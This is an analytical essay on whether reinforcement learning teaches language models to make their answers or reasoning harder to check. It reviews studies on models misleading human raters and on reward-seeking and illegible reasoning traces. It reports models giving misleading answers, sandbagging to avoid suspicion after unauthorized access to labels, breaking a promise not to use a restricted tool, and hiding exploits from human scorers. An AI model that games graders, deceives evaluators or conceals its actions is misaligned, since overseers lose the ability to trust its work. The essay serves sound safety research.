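The second explanation, signal jamming, works even if every hour costs the same, but it assumes that buyers don't know how long an honest quote takes. Suppose they expect every contractor to stall for 30 minutes. After a 90-minute visit, they conclude that an honest quote takes 60 minutes and that the next visit will also take 90. If one contractor stopped stalling, the visit would take 60 minutes, and buyers would conclude that an honest quote takes 30 minutes and the next visit only 60. They would then be more willing to get a second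 quote, so each contractor has to keep stalling even though buyers work out the honest time correctly.

In both cases the buyer learns the seller's true price, and the delay only discourages comparison with other sellers, so a monopolist in this model has no reason to obfuscate. A rater who checks an answer instead has to find a flaw in the answer itself.

### When hiding information pays

A more recent model is closer to the rater's problem. Linhares and Monte (2025), in *Strategic Obfuscation*, consider one firm and one buyer, neither of whom knows whether the product is good. The buyer gains *B* from a good product and loses *C* on a bad one. Without further information, she buys if the chance that it is good exceeds

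$$\mu_{\text{ind}} = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

The firm doesn't choose what to tell her. It chooses how costly it is for her to find out, through a parameter λ:

$$\text{cost of learning} = \lambda\left(H(\mu_0) - \mathbb{E}[H(\mu)]\right)$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty; μ₀ is her belief before learning, and μ is her belief afterwards. If λ is zero, she learns the quality without effort. If λ is high enough, she learns nothing. For values in between, she decides how much to learn and sometimes makes a mistake.

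The firm's best choice depends on what the buyer would do without learning anything. The table applies the model to invented figures, with a gain of 2 from a good product.

| Loss from a bad product | Chance that it is good | Buyer without information | Firm's best choice | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Buys | Make learning too costly | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | Does not buy | Make learning moderately costly | 28% |
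| 3 | 25% | Does not buy | Make learning free | 25% |

In the second row, full information would lead to a sale 25% of the time. A moderate cost of learning raises this to 28%, and a quarter of those sales are of bad products. In the third row, a mistake is so expensive that the buyer needs strong evidence, so the firm does best by making the evidence free.

If we read "buy" as "approve", complexity helps a model most when the rater approves any answer without a visible error. It can backfire when the rater rejects whatever is hard to follow. Based on the third row, one possible remedy is to penalize raters more for false approvals.

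### From a seller to a language model

Applied to a model and its rater, the argument for strategic obfuscation has five premises:

1. The rater's verdict sets the reward, either directly or through a reward model trained on such verdicts.
2. Reading and checking cost the rater time or effort.
3. A more complex answer makes an error costlier to find.
4. The rater rewards an answer whose errors go unnoticed.
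5. The model sometimes writes complex answers, so training can find and reinforce them.

A time limit is an extreme form of convex cost, because a rater can use minutes freely up to the limit but gets none after it. Every minute the rater spends understanding an answer therefore leaves one less for checking it.

If *q* is the share of answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the rater approves and *m* the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, the average reward is

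$$\bar r = q\,a + (1-q)\,m$$

Suppose half of a model's plain answers and half of its complex answers are right. A rater approves every right answer, but also approves 30% of the wrong plain answers and 60% of the wrong complex ones. If each approval earns a reward of 1, plain answers earn 0.65 on average and complex ones earn 0.80, so training makes complex answers more common without making the model more accurate.

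The policy gradient reinforces answers that score above average, and in this example complex answers do. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone or representing the rater at all.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the rater. If 90% of answers were correct, the difference between complex and plain answers would shrink from 0.15 to 0.03, because there would be fewer errors to hide. In the original example, complex answers would lose their advantage if the rater also rejected 30% of the correct ones.

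### How to distinguish it from the length heuristic

Answers can also grow because evaluators treat length as a sign of quality, as Singhal and colleagues found reward models often do. Longer answers can then score higher even if they contain no errors to hide. Experimenters could distinguish this explanation from error hiding by changing the answers or the rater's task.

| Change | If complexity hides errors | If raters take length as quality |
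|---|---|---|
| Give raters much more time | Approval of complex wrong answers falls | Approval may stay high |
| Compare right answers only | Complexity brings no advantage | Longer answers still win |
| Add text that raters can easily skip | Little effect | Approval rises |
| Make an answer harder to follow at the same length | More errors go unnoticed | No effect |
| Show raters where the error is | The advantage disappears | Longer answers keep some advantage |

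Giving raters more time is the most obvious test, though not a decisive one, because raters may rely on length when they are in a hurry. More time could therefore weaken that reliance as well as any tendency of complexity to hide errors. Comparing correct answers is more informative, because they contain no errors to hide.

Persuasive content is another possible explanation. An invented quotation can win approval for a short, clear answer, without relying on either length or complexity.

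### A test with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on imitations of human judgement makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. It compared models on two tasks, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with PPO.

In the question-answering task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

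The evaluators did not provide the training rewards. For question answering, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. The task-specific model learned from earlier human judgements of such arguments, and the general model learned from people's preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two simplest available tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests.

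| Task and training reward | Evaluators' accuracy, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three settings, while the models' accuracy barely changed.

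The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's output. On the questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They worked close to the time limit in both tasks, so the limit may well have mattered, but Wen and colleagues did not vary it.

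They did vary the reward, and when they trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and false approvals rose far less. This supports the first and fourth premises, since the increase in false approvals depended on a reward that wrong answers could earn.

The published figures also allow a rough check of the length heuristic, which should raise approval of right answers as well as wrong ones. If the model's accuracy stays constant, the rise in approvals equals the increase in false approvals minus the increase in false rejections, and the rise in mistaken verdicts equals the sum of those two increases. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and mistaken verdicts by 14.4, so nearly all the change came from false approvals, and false rejections hardly changed.

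For the questions, the same calculation shows false rejections falling by about one point with the general reward model and rising by about five points with the task-specific one. Evaluators had been rejecting many correct answers, and they did not become noticeably more willing to approve them. This pattern is more consistent with evaluators missing errors than with evaluators preferring longer answers.

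### Was it length, complexity or persuasion?

Wen and colleagues did not analyse response length, so their results cannot show how much it contributed. Their examples and the evaluators' comments provide more evidence about complexity and persuasion than about length.

On the questions, persuasion is a better explanation than complexity. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent, which probably made them easier to follow. The trained model was also better at making up evidence. In one case it supported a wrong claim about the economics of academic journals with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

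Such a claim was hard to check because the passage was 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and few people can read that much in three minutes. An invented quotation was therefore hard to refute no matter how simply the model wrote, and the third premise, that errors are harder to find in a complex answer, explains little of the difficulty.

The programs fit the third premise better. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more branching paths. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear structure helped the evaluator locate the error. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but its nested loops and conditions were hard to follow. The evaluator resorted to writing tests, and the program passed all of them.

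But the tangled code cannot have earned reward by confusing a reader, because no reader took part in training. The reward came from two automatic tests, which give a clear program and a tangled one the same score if their outputs match. A simpler explanation for the approvals is that training taught the model to pass simple tests, and the evaluators also relied on simple tests. As a side effect, the code's poor readability may have made them rely on tests more.

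One could separate these explanations by rewriting the incorrect programs in clear, modular form without changing what they do. If evaluators then found more of the errors, complexity had helped hide them. If not, the programs' success on simple tests would be enough to explain the approvals.

The experiment provides no evidence of intent either. Wen and colleagues tested their trained model with a method that uses a model's internal activations and had previously detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly. It did little better than chance. This may be because the model did not represent its errors as deception, or because the method does not transfer between models.

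### The 2026 reply

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found problems that the original paper does not mention. In the question-answering runs, the code cut the input so short that the model did not have enough of the story to determine the right answer in about 86–88% of cases, as assessed by GPT-4o. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story.

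The model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the reward model could identify right answers only by how convincing the arguments sounded. In Linhares and Monte's terms, the experimenters had already made information too hard to obtain, so the model didn't need to make it harder through complexity. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

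They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return even with the cut stories, so it also depended on the choice of model or prompt.

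In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged denser programs, in which case the poor readability would have a cause unrelated to the evaluators. The limit also means that false approvals rose without long programs.

According to the reply, Wen and colleagues defend the missing information as part of the design, because human evaluators often have limited information too. They add that judges in an earlier study did not have the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues respond that those judges had other aids for checking the arguments. The defence is somewhat convincing as a description of hurried raters, but it does not fit the paper's claim to have used a standard training procedure, because a developer would normally make sure that a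 model receives the text it has to answer questions about.

Evaluators did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers, and the reply by Chandna and colleagues does not overturn that finding. They did not repeat the human study, test the task-specific reward model or retrain the programming model. Their reply does undermine the inference that ordinary preference training would have the same effect when the model can learn to be right. Even then, some answers would be wrong, and nobody has measured whether people would find those errors harder to spot than before. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how far this experiment shows models acting on it.

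## Can the obfuscation explanation hold when a program checks the answer?

The obfuscation explanation fails when the program only compares the final answer with a known one, because the text before that answer cannot affect the reward. It is possible when part of the reward comes from a judge model or reward model that sees the whole response. A model might also write as if a reader were present when there is none, and experiments from 2026 on models that reason about their graders are relevant to that possibility.

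### The premises applied to a program

Strategic obfuscation requires an evaluator who sets the reward, must put effort into checking answers, misses more errors in complex text, and approves answers whose errors they miss. The model must also sometimes write complex text.

Models do sometimes write tangled traces, but the mathematics verifier that sets the reward checks only the final answer, so a complex argument doesn't make errors harder for it to find. The check takes almost no compute however confusing the argument is, whereas a person with three minutes may run out of time.

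A program that checks only the final answer misses every error in the reasoning, however obvious. If the answer is right, the model gets the same reward whether a mistake is plain in the second line or hidden in pages of algebra, so it gains nothing by hiding it. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* makes a similar point about cheating, which this kind of checker reinforces as strongly as honest work.

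The program could reject a correct final answer because it is written in a complicated form. If the known answer is 1/2 and the model writes a long trigonometric expression with the same value, a simple comparison fails and the model loses reward. The reward therefore favors plainly written final answers.

### The invariance argument

Let *z* be a trace, *a* the answer extracted from the response and *V* the verifier's score. For two traces that end in the same answer,

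$$R(z_1, a) - R(z_2, a) = V(a) - V(a) = 0$$

Replacing a trace with a more confusing one that gives the same answer therefore doesn't change the reward, whether that answer is right or wrong. If both traces appear in the same GRPO group, they also get the same advantage.

If a KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, the formula for the best possible policy implies that

$$\frac{\pi^\star(z_1, a)}{\pi^\star(z_2, a)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_1, a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_2, a)}$$

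If the reference model writes the clear trace three times as often as the confusing one, the best policy does too.

Human ratings can produce a very different result. In the earlier example, raters approved complex wrong answers at a rate of 0.6 and plain ones at 0.3. If a reward model's scores matched those rates and the KL penalty strength were 0.04, the difference would multiply the odds of a complex wrong answer over a plain one by *e*^7.5, or about 1,800.

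Responses that earn the same reward can still receive different updates. GRPO's division by length can make wrong responses longer even though they all score zero, but it depends only on the number of tokens, not on how hard they are to follow. Training can also reinforce tangled traces by chance, if the only right answers in a group happen to follow them. In another group it may reinforce clear traces, so chance alone doesn't consistently favour confusing ones.

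### Why traces can still become more confusing

The invariance argument rests on comparing traces that end in the same answer. But training also changes how often the model gives each answer, so a writing style that tends to accompany correct answers can become more common as those answers do.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain mathematically how traits that the reward does not target become more or less common. Their derivation recovers the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a trait's average in a population. When they applied it to language models trained with GRPO, its estimates closely tracked the changes they measured in samples.

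In a simplified version, training changes the probability of each response in proportion to its advantage, with step size η. The average of a trait *T* then changes by its covariance with the reward:

$$\Delta \bar{T} = \eta\,\text{Cov}(T, R)$$

Let *T* measure how hard a response is to follow. For responses to one question, the covariance splits into two terms:

$$\text{Cov}(T, R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(T, R \mid a)\big] + \text{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[T \mid a],\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid a]\big)$$

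The term before the plus sign compares responses that give the same answer. Obfuscation would make it positive, because among responses with the same wrong answer, those that are harder to follow would receive higher rewards. With a verifier, the term is exactly zero because *a* determines *R*.

The term after the plus sign compares different answers, and it can be positive even with a perfect verifier. Suppose a model writes half of its responses in a private shorthand, and 60% of these are right, compared with 50% of the plainly written ones. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, so training makes the shorthand more common. A human reader would find the responses harder to follow, but the reader's confusion did not increase the reward.

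Confusing traces after training with a verifier are not evidence of strategic obfuscation. Tang and colleagues report that simply scaling up reinforcement learning from a base model often produces traces that are hard to read, even though the reward didn't depend on a reader whom the model could confuse.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, also examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantitatively describes the training pressures behind such changes, and the team tested it on several training pipelines and models. Any of several pressures could make confusing text more common, so measuring the increase alone cannot show that obfuscation is the cause.

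### Judge models that see the whole response

Some training uses a judge model instead of a program. If the judge receives only the extracted answer and the known correct answer, the invariance argument still holds. It fails when the judge sees the whole response, because the wording can then change the score.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against rubrics and measured how much it gained from the judge's mistakes. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that three stronger models all rejected. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. When the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the share did not trend upward, staying between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions.

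Training also widened the gap between the two judges. GPT-4o mini wrongly credited about two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B on the untrained model's answers, and about seven times as many over the training runs.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another 35%, the judge credited something that wasn't stated in the answer. In the remaining 29%, the judge matched too loosely, for example by accepting a related concept in place of the right one.

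The model can benefit from such mistakes without writing complicated text, since a short, clear answer can also mention one required item and omit the other. The proportions barely changed during training, which suggests that the model exploited the same weaknesses more and did not develop new ways to hide errors. But the categories describe the judge's mistakes, not how readable the answers were. The answers became much longer, and a missing item could still be easier to overlook in a long answer.

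Obfuscation is therefore possible again when a judge grades the whole response, but these results show only that the model exploited the judge, not that it used obfuscation to do so. Rewriting the answers in plain language, as with the incorrect programs, would test this. If the judge then stopped giving them credit, the complexity had helped hide the gap.

### Checkers that accept several answers

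A lax program might accept a response that lists several answers if any of them is correct. Each extra answer then raises the chance of passing, as each further attempt did in the repeated-attempts example. On AIME, a response listing all 1,000 possible answers would always pass.

A checker that accepts a correct answer anywhere in the response rewards longer responses that contain more wrong answers. The model can exploit this without obfuscation, because making the guesses harder to follow earns nothing extra. A numbered list of guesses gets the same reward as the same guesses scattered through a dense argument.

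Something closer to obfuscation could appear if developers added a rule against multiple answers. If the program rejected any response with two boxed answers but accepted a second candidate written as a side remark, training would favour side remarks. A person would still notice the second answer immediately, so text that gets past a program need not be hard for people to follow.

### Pipelines that mix verifiable and preference rewards

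In its discussion of how training selects behaviors, Redwood Research gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Such a reward has the form

$$R = V(a) + w\,S(z, a)$$

where *S* is the reward model's score and *w* its weight. For two responses with the same answer, the verifier's part cancels and the difference is *w* times the difference in *S*. The reward model alone then determines which response training favours, however small *w* is.

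GRPO can make this preference as strong as the one for correct answers. Suppose a model fails a question four times, the reward model scores the attempts 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and *w* is 0.1. The rewards are 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Under a plain verifier, a group with two right and two wrong answers also gets advantages of ±1. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages for the four failed attempts are only ±0.005.

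The model would learn nothing from those four failures with a plain verifier. The mixed reward trains it to give the kind of wrong answer that the reward model scores higher. If the reward model learned from people who miss errors in complicated answers, this is strategic obfuscation, and it is strongest on questions the model cannot solve.

A reward model can directly reward obfuscation only in the text it scores. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model for R1 scored only the final summary, so it did not directly reward confusing reasoning traces. The same parameters produce both the trace and the summary, though, so a style that training reinforces in one could spread to the other.

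### Styles inherited from earlier training

Most models have already learned ways of writing before they are trained with a verifier. Redwood Research compares these starting tendencies to priors in Bayesian updating, because they influence the outcome along with the reward. Under the invariance argument, these tendencies alone determine which trace the model produces among those that end in the same answer.

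If earlier preference training taught a model to surround weak steps with qualifications because this made raters miss the mistakes, a verifier would neither reward nor remove the habit. The qualifications would be left over from real obfuscation that the verifier did not cause.

Inheritance from earlier training can explain why a model has a style at the start of a run, but not why the style becomes more common. For the style to spread, it would have to correlate with correct answers, or the loss would have to favour it. Inheritance also fits R1-Zero poorly because that model had only been pretrained before reinforcement learning, though its pretraining data could have supplied some habits.

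### Models that reason about what their grader wants

In every case so far, training can favour a style even if the model doesn't represent its grader. A model that does might write for a human reader even when only a program sets the reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define reward-seeking as representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking, by contrast, is behavior that raises the reward in an unintended way. A model can learn to mark every difficult test to be skipped without reasoning about the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well if it believes that good behavior earns reward.

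A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented memos, articles and other documents. In one set, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users preferred explicit loops. The other set reversed these preferences. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

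$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

*f* is the feature, such as list comprehensions, and the rate is how often it appears in the model's code. *G* is the grader, *D* is the other party, and the subscripts show what each prefers. The documents give the two parties conflicting preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

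The experimenters applied the method to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set swapped what the grader rewarded with what the leaders wanted.

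| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, notes that both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The gap between the rates for the two sets is therefore more informative than either rate alone. To check the method, the team applied it to models trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party for each model on short Python tasks. A version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

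These measurements cover coding style and honesty, not the length or readability of traces. They show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it predicts will earn reward, but they don't show that such a model writes confusingly. The late version of o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it was following the grader. On the team's reward-seeking tests, the two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts. A model trying to hide its reasoning from a reader would be unlikely to write this.

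Models sometimes hide what they did. The longer paper describes a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task and submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". According to Hindustan Times, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in June 2026 reverse-engineered the system that generated their answer keys. They then spent days building a way to hide this because they were concerned that a human scorer might read their transcripts and disqualify them.

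In both cases, the models had a reason to conceal something because someone might check, a reason that an answer-checking program would not have given them. A model can therefore have a motive to obfuscate if it believes someone will read the trace, but not if it correctly believes that only the answer counts. However, neither account describes the models using long or complicated reasoning to conceal anything, or shows that training had rewarded concealment. The evidence so far shows reward-seeking and some concealment, but not deliberately confusing traces.

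An answer-only verifier would not reinforce such concealment by itself, because it gives the same reward to a trace that hides something and an open one with the same answer. Training could instead reinforce a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, if that habit leads to more right answers or more successful exploits. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes this reward-seeking habit more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. The framework of van der Weij and colleagues similarly predicts that, for the same amount of computation, varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Guessing what the grader rewards can help in all of them, so varied training would favour it over a trick that works in only one.

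The habit may also depend on signs that the model is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the regular version on alignment tests that did not involve grading. It misbehaved on those tests only when a grader was clearly visible and the prompt stated that the model would be graded. If writing for a reader works the same way, a model's traces could differ between tests that mention a human reader and tests that don't.

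### What the competing explanations predict

Obfuscation is one of four explanations for longer responses, and the table lists their predictions, which partly differ. The obfuscation row assumes an evaluator who sees the whole response, because obfuscation predicts no growth with a verifier that checks only the final answer.

| Explanation | Wrong answers | Questions already solved | Questions never solved | Loss without length bias |
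|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further attempts | Long, since hard questions take more attempts | Little growth if the model can tell that it is right | Growth only as a habit from questions where more attempts help | Growth continues while it improves accuracy |
| Length bias of the loss | Grow more than right answers | Shorter under PPO; no direct effect under GRPO if every answer is right | Longer under PPO; no direct effect under GRPO | This part of the growth disappears |
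| Credit spread over padding | Longer only if the habit carries over | More text after the first right answer, as a habit | Longer only if the habit carries over | Growth continues |
| Obfuscation | Longer or harder to follow, and approved more often | No growth, since there are no errors to hide | Strongest growth, since only missed errors earn approval | Growth continues |

All four explanations allow for longer wrong answers, so length alone does not show concealment, and the loss can produce them even when no one reads the answers. Liu and colleagues got much shorter wrong answers with a loss that does not divide by length, while keeping the same verifier and nearly the same accuracy. If the wrong answers had been long in order to hide errors, removing that division would not have taken away the reason for their length.

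On questions that a model never solves, a verifier gives every response the same low score, so making a response more complex cannot raise its score. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on such problems, its responses still grew longer with PPO but became shorter with GRPO. This difference is consistent with the loss causing the changes in length. If obfuscation were the cause, responses should grow under both algorithms, and only if an evaluator approved some of the wrong answers.

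Ring-Zero's responses also grew longer on questions it already answered correctly on the first try, where there were no errors to hide. Habitual re-checking fits this growth better than obfuscation does.

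## Why can reasoning become hard to read when no reader affects the reward?

A reward for the final answer doesn't keep the reasoning readable, so traces can become opaque even if confusing a reader doesn't increase the reward. Part of the best-known evidence for opaque traces came from a faulty set-up, and the rest has explanations that don't involve a reader. These traces are the strongest apparent counterexample to the invariance argument because they look like concealment.

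### Fourteen models and their illegible traces

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on science questions from GPQA. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. Jose split the traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score each one. Higher scores meant the text was harder to follow, and text that scored above 5 was difficult to monitor.

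Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, mostly late in the trace, but gave the final answer in clear prose. In one of R1's chemistry traces, "benzyne" became "benz Sibelius", and the answer later appeared among unrelated words. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, almost never wrote this way, so reinforcement learning seemed the likely cause.

Jose then cut each of QwQ's traces where it became illegible and made the model answer from the readable part alone, which lowered accuracy by 53%. Jose also had QwQ answer each question 100 times. Clearer traces were right more often on some questions and less often on others, and the average correlation between legibility and success was close to zero.

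The illegible text therefore seems to matter in the first test but not in the second. Both results can be true because the first test compares illegible reasoning with no further reasoning, while the second compares it with clear reasoning. Suppose 50 of 100 responses become illegible halfway through and 50 stay clear, and 30 answers in each group are right. Legibility is then uncorrelated with success. If the illegible responses had to stop halfway, perhaps only 14 of them would be right, a fall of 53%. In this example, the model needed to keep reasoning, but it could have done so just as well in plain English.

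Cutting the clear traces at the same points would show whether the odd language mattered. If they lost as many correct answers, stopping early would explain the fall in accuracy. A later rerun with chunks of 500 characters gave similar results, but using smaller chunks does not provide this comparison.

### A rerun on another host

The result for R1 did not replicate. Jose had used a copy of the model hosted by an outside company. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the same code with a copy hosted by another company.

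| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

On the original host, R1's traces for some questions were especially illegible, with an average score of 7 or more. There, 78% of its answers to these questions were wrong, compared with 48% on the new host. The garbled text was therefore not a private language that helped R1 reason better, and much of it probably came from how the original host ran the model.

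Jose accepted that bad set-ups had contaminated the results and that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose still finds the two QwQ tests interesting and thinks, without much confidence, that they depend less on the host. The scoring is also a weakness, since other researchers found that judge models gave conflicting legibility scores and may have marked traces down for Chinese words that made sense in context.

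DeepSeek also reported that the reasoning traces of its own R1-Zero model were hard to read and mixed languages.

### Odd words around readable reasoning

In 2026, another group deliberately tried to produce illegible reasoning. They trained distilled R1 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics problems. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, worked best. At a high temperature and with a bonus for varied text, traces on grade-school problems gradually filled with words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", while accuracy held steady or rose.

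The calculations that solved the problem stayed in plain language between the odd words. When the group instead rewarded a model for moving away from its original writing style, it often solved the problem clearly and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation. Under very tight length targets, models guessed rather than developing a compressed code.

These experiments suggest a different interpretation of Jose's first test, because cutting a trace at the first illegible passage may also remove short readable steps that the model needs to reach its answer. However, the group judged the odd words useless from reading the traces and did not measure accuracy without them. They also used small models and a higher temperature than developers normally would.

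### Can a weaker model use the reasoning?

A more practical test of legibility is whether another model can use a trace to solve the problem. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. They gave the start of a correct trace to a weaker model, with 1 or 3.8 billion parameters, and had it finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer openings and averaged the weaker models' success rates.

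The table ranks some of the 12 models by how much their traces helped and by how short they were.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

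Roytburg and colleagues provide weak evidence that training for accuracy makes reasoning traces less useful to other models. They conclude that the highest-performing models rank lowest for helping weaker ones. This is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi K2 Thinking and R1 are also among the four most accurate models, and they rank first and third for helpfulness. The reported correlation between accuracy and helpfulness is −0.39, and the correlation calculated from the overall rankings of the 12 models is only about −0.17.

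Length correlated more strongly with helpfulness, at 0.68. A short trace can omit steps that a weak model needs written down but a strong one doesn't. If length mainly made the reasoning harder to follow, longer traces should have helped weaker models less. R1's high rank also makes it unlikely that its traces are normally gibberish, since a model with 1 billion parameters could hardly use gibberish to finish a problem.

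On mathematics, weak models also judged a trace's correctness more accurately when it came from a model whose traces helped them more. On the science questions, this advantage disappeared after accounting for length, perhaps because checking answers to them takes factual knowledge that small models lack.

### Drift when nothing holds the language in place

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that if the reward depends only on the answer, a model's text can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering its expected reward. Fine-tuning on worked solutions limits this drift because the model has to match a fixed set of texts. They note that the theorem shows only that the reward allows drift, and that something else has to cause it.

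Reasoning may become harder to read by chance. Accidental reinforcement doesn't favour any particular phrase, but there are far more ways to write unclearly than clearly, so a model that starts with clear English and changes at random will probably become less clear. A KL penalty or further fine-tuning can move it back towards clear English.

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small base models on grade-school problems, either with a verifier or by fine-tuning on worked solutions. Other small models then read part of each trace, without the question, and guessed its final answer. For Llama and Gemma, which could solve very few of the problems before training, the guesses were less accurate after training with a verifier than after fine-tuning. For Qwen, which could already solve many, the guesses were about equally accurate after either kind of training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that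 drift arises when a model has to learn something new.

Separate Llama runs also had more trouble reading each other's traces after training with a verifier, and so did separate Gemma runs. This suggests that each run drifted in its own direction, as expected if the changes were random. If the models had been converging on a better language for reasoning, the runs should have become more alike.

The gap in this comparison may come partly from fine-tuning making traces clearer, since every run learns the same clear style from worked solutions. Measuring the base models' traces in the same way would have helped separate the two effects.

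Sullivan and Koller prove that limiting drift also limits the reward a model can reach. They take this to suggest that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance, but their measure of drift does not support that conclusion. The measure covers answers as well as reasoning traces, and it grows without limit as a model stops making mistakes that people make.

Suppose people solve a problem half of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do except that it gives one of their correct solutions 99.9% of the time. Its drift is 2.8 by this measure. At 99.9999%, its drift is 6.2, although a person might still have written any of its traces.

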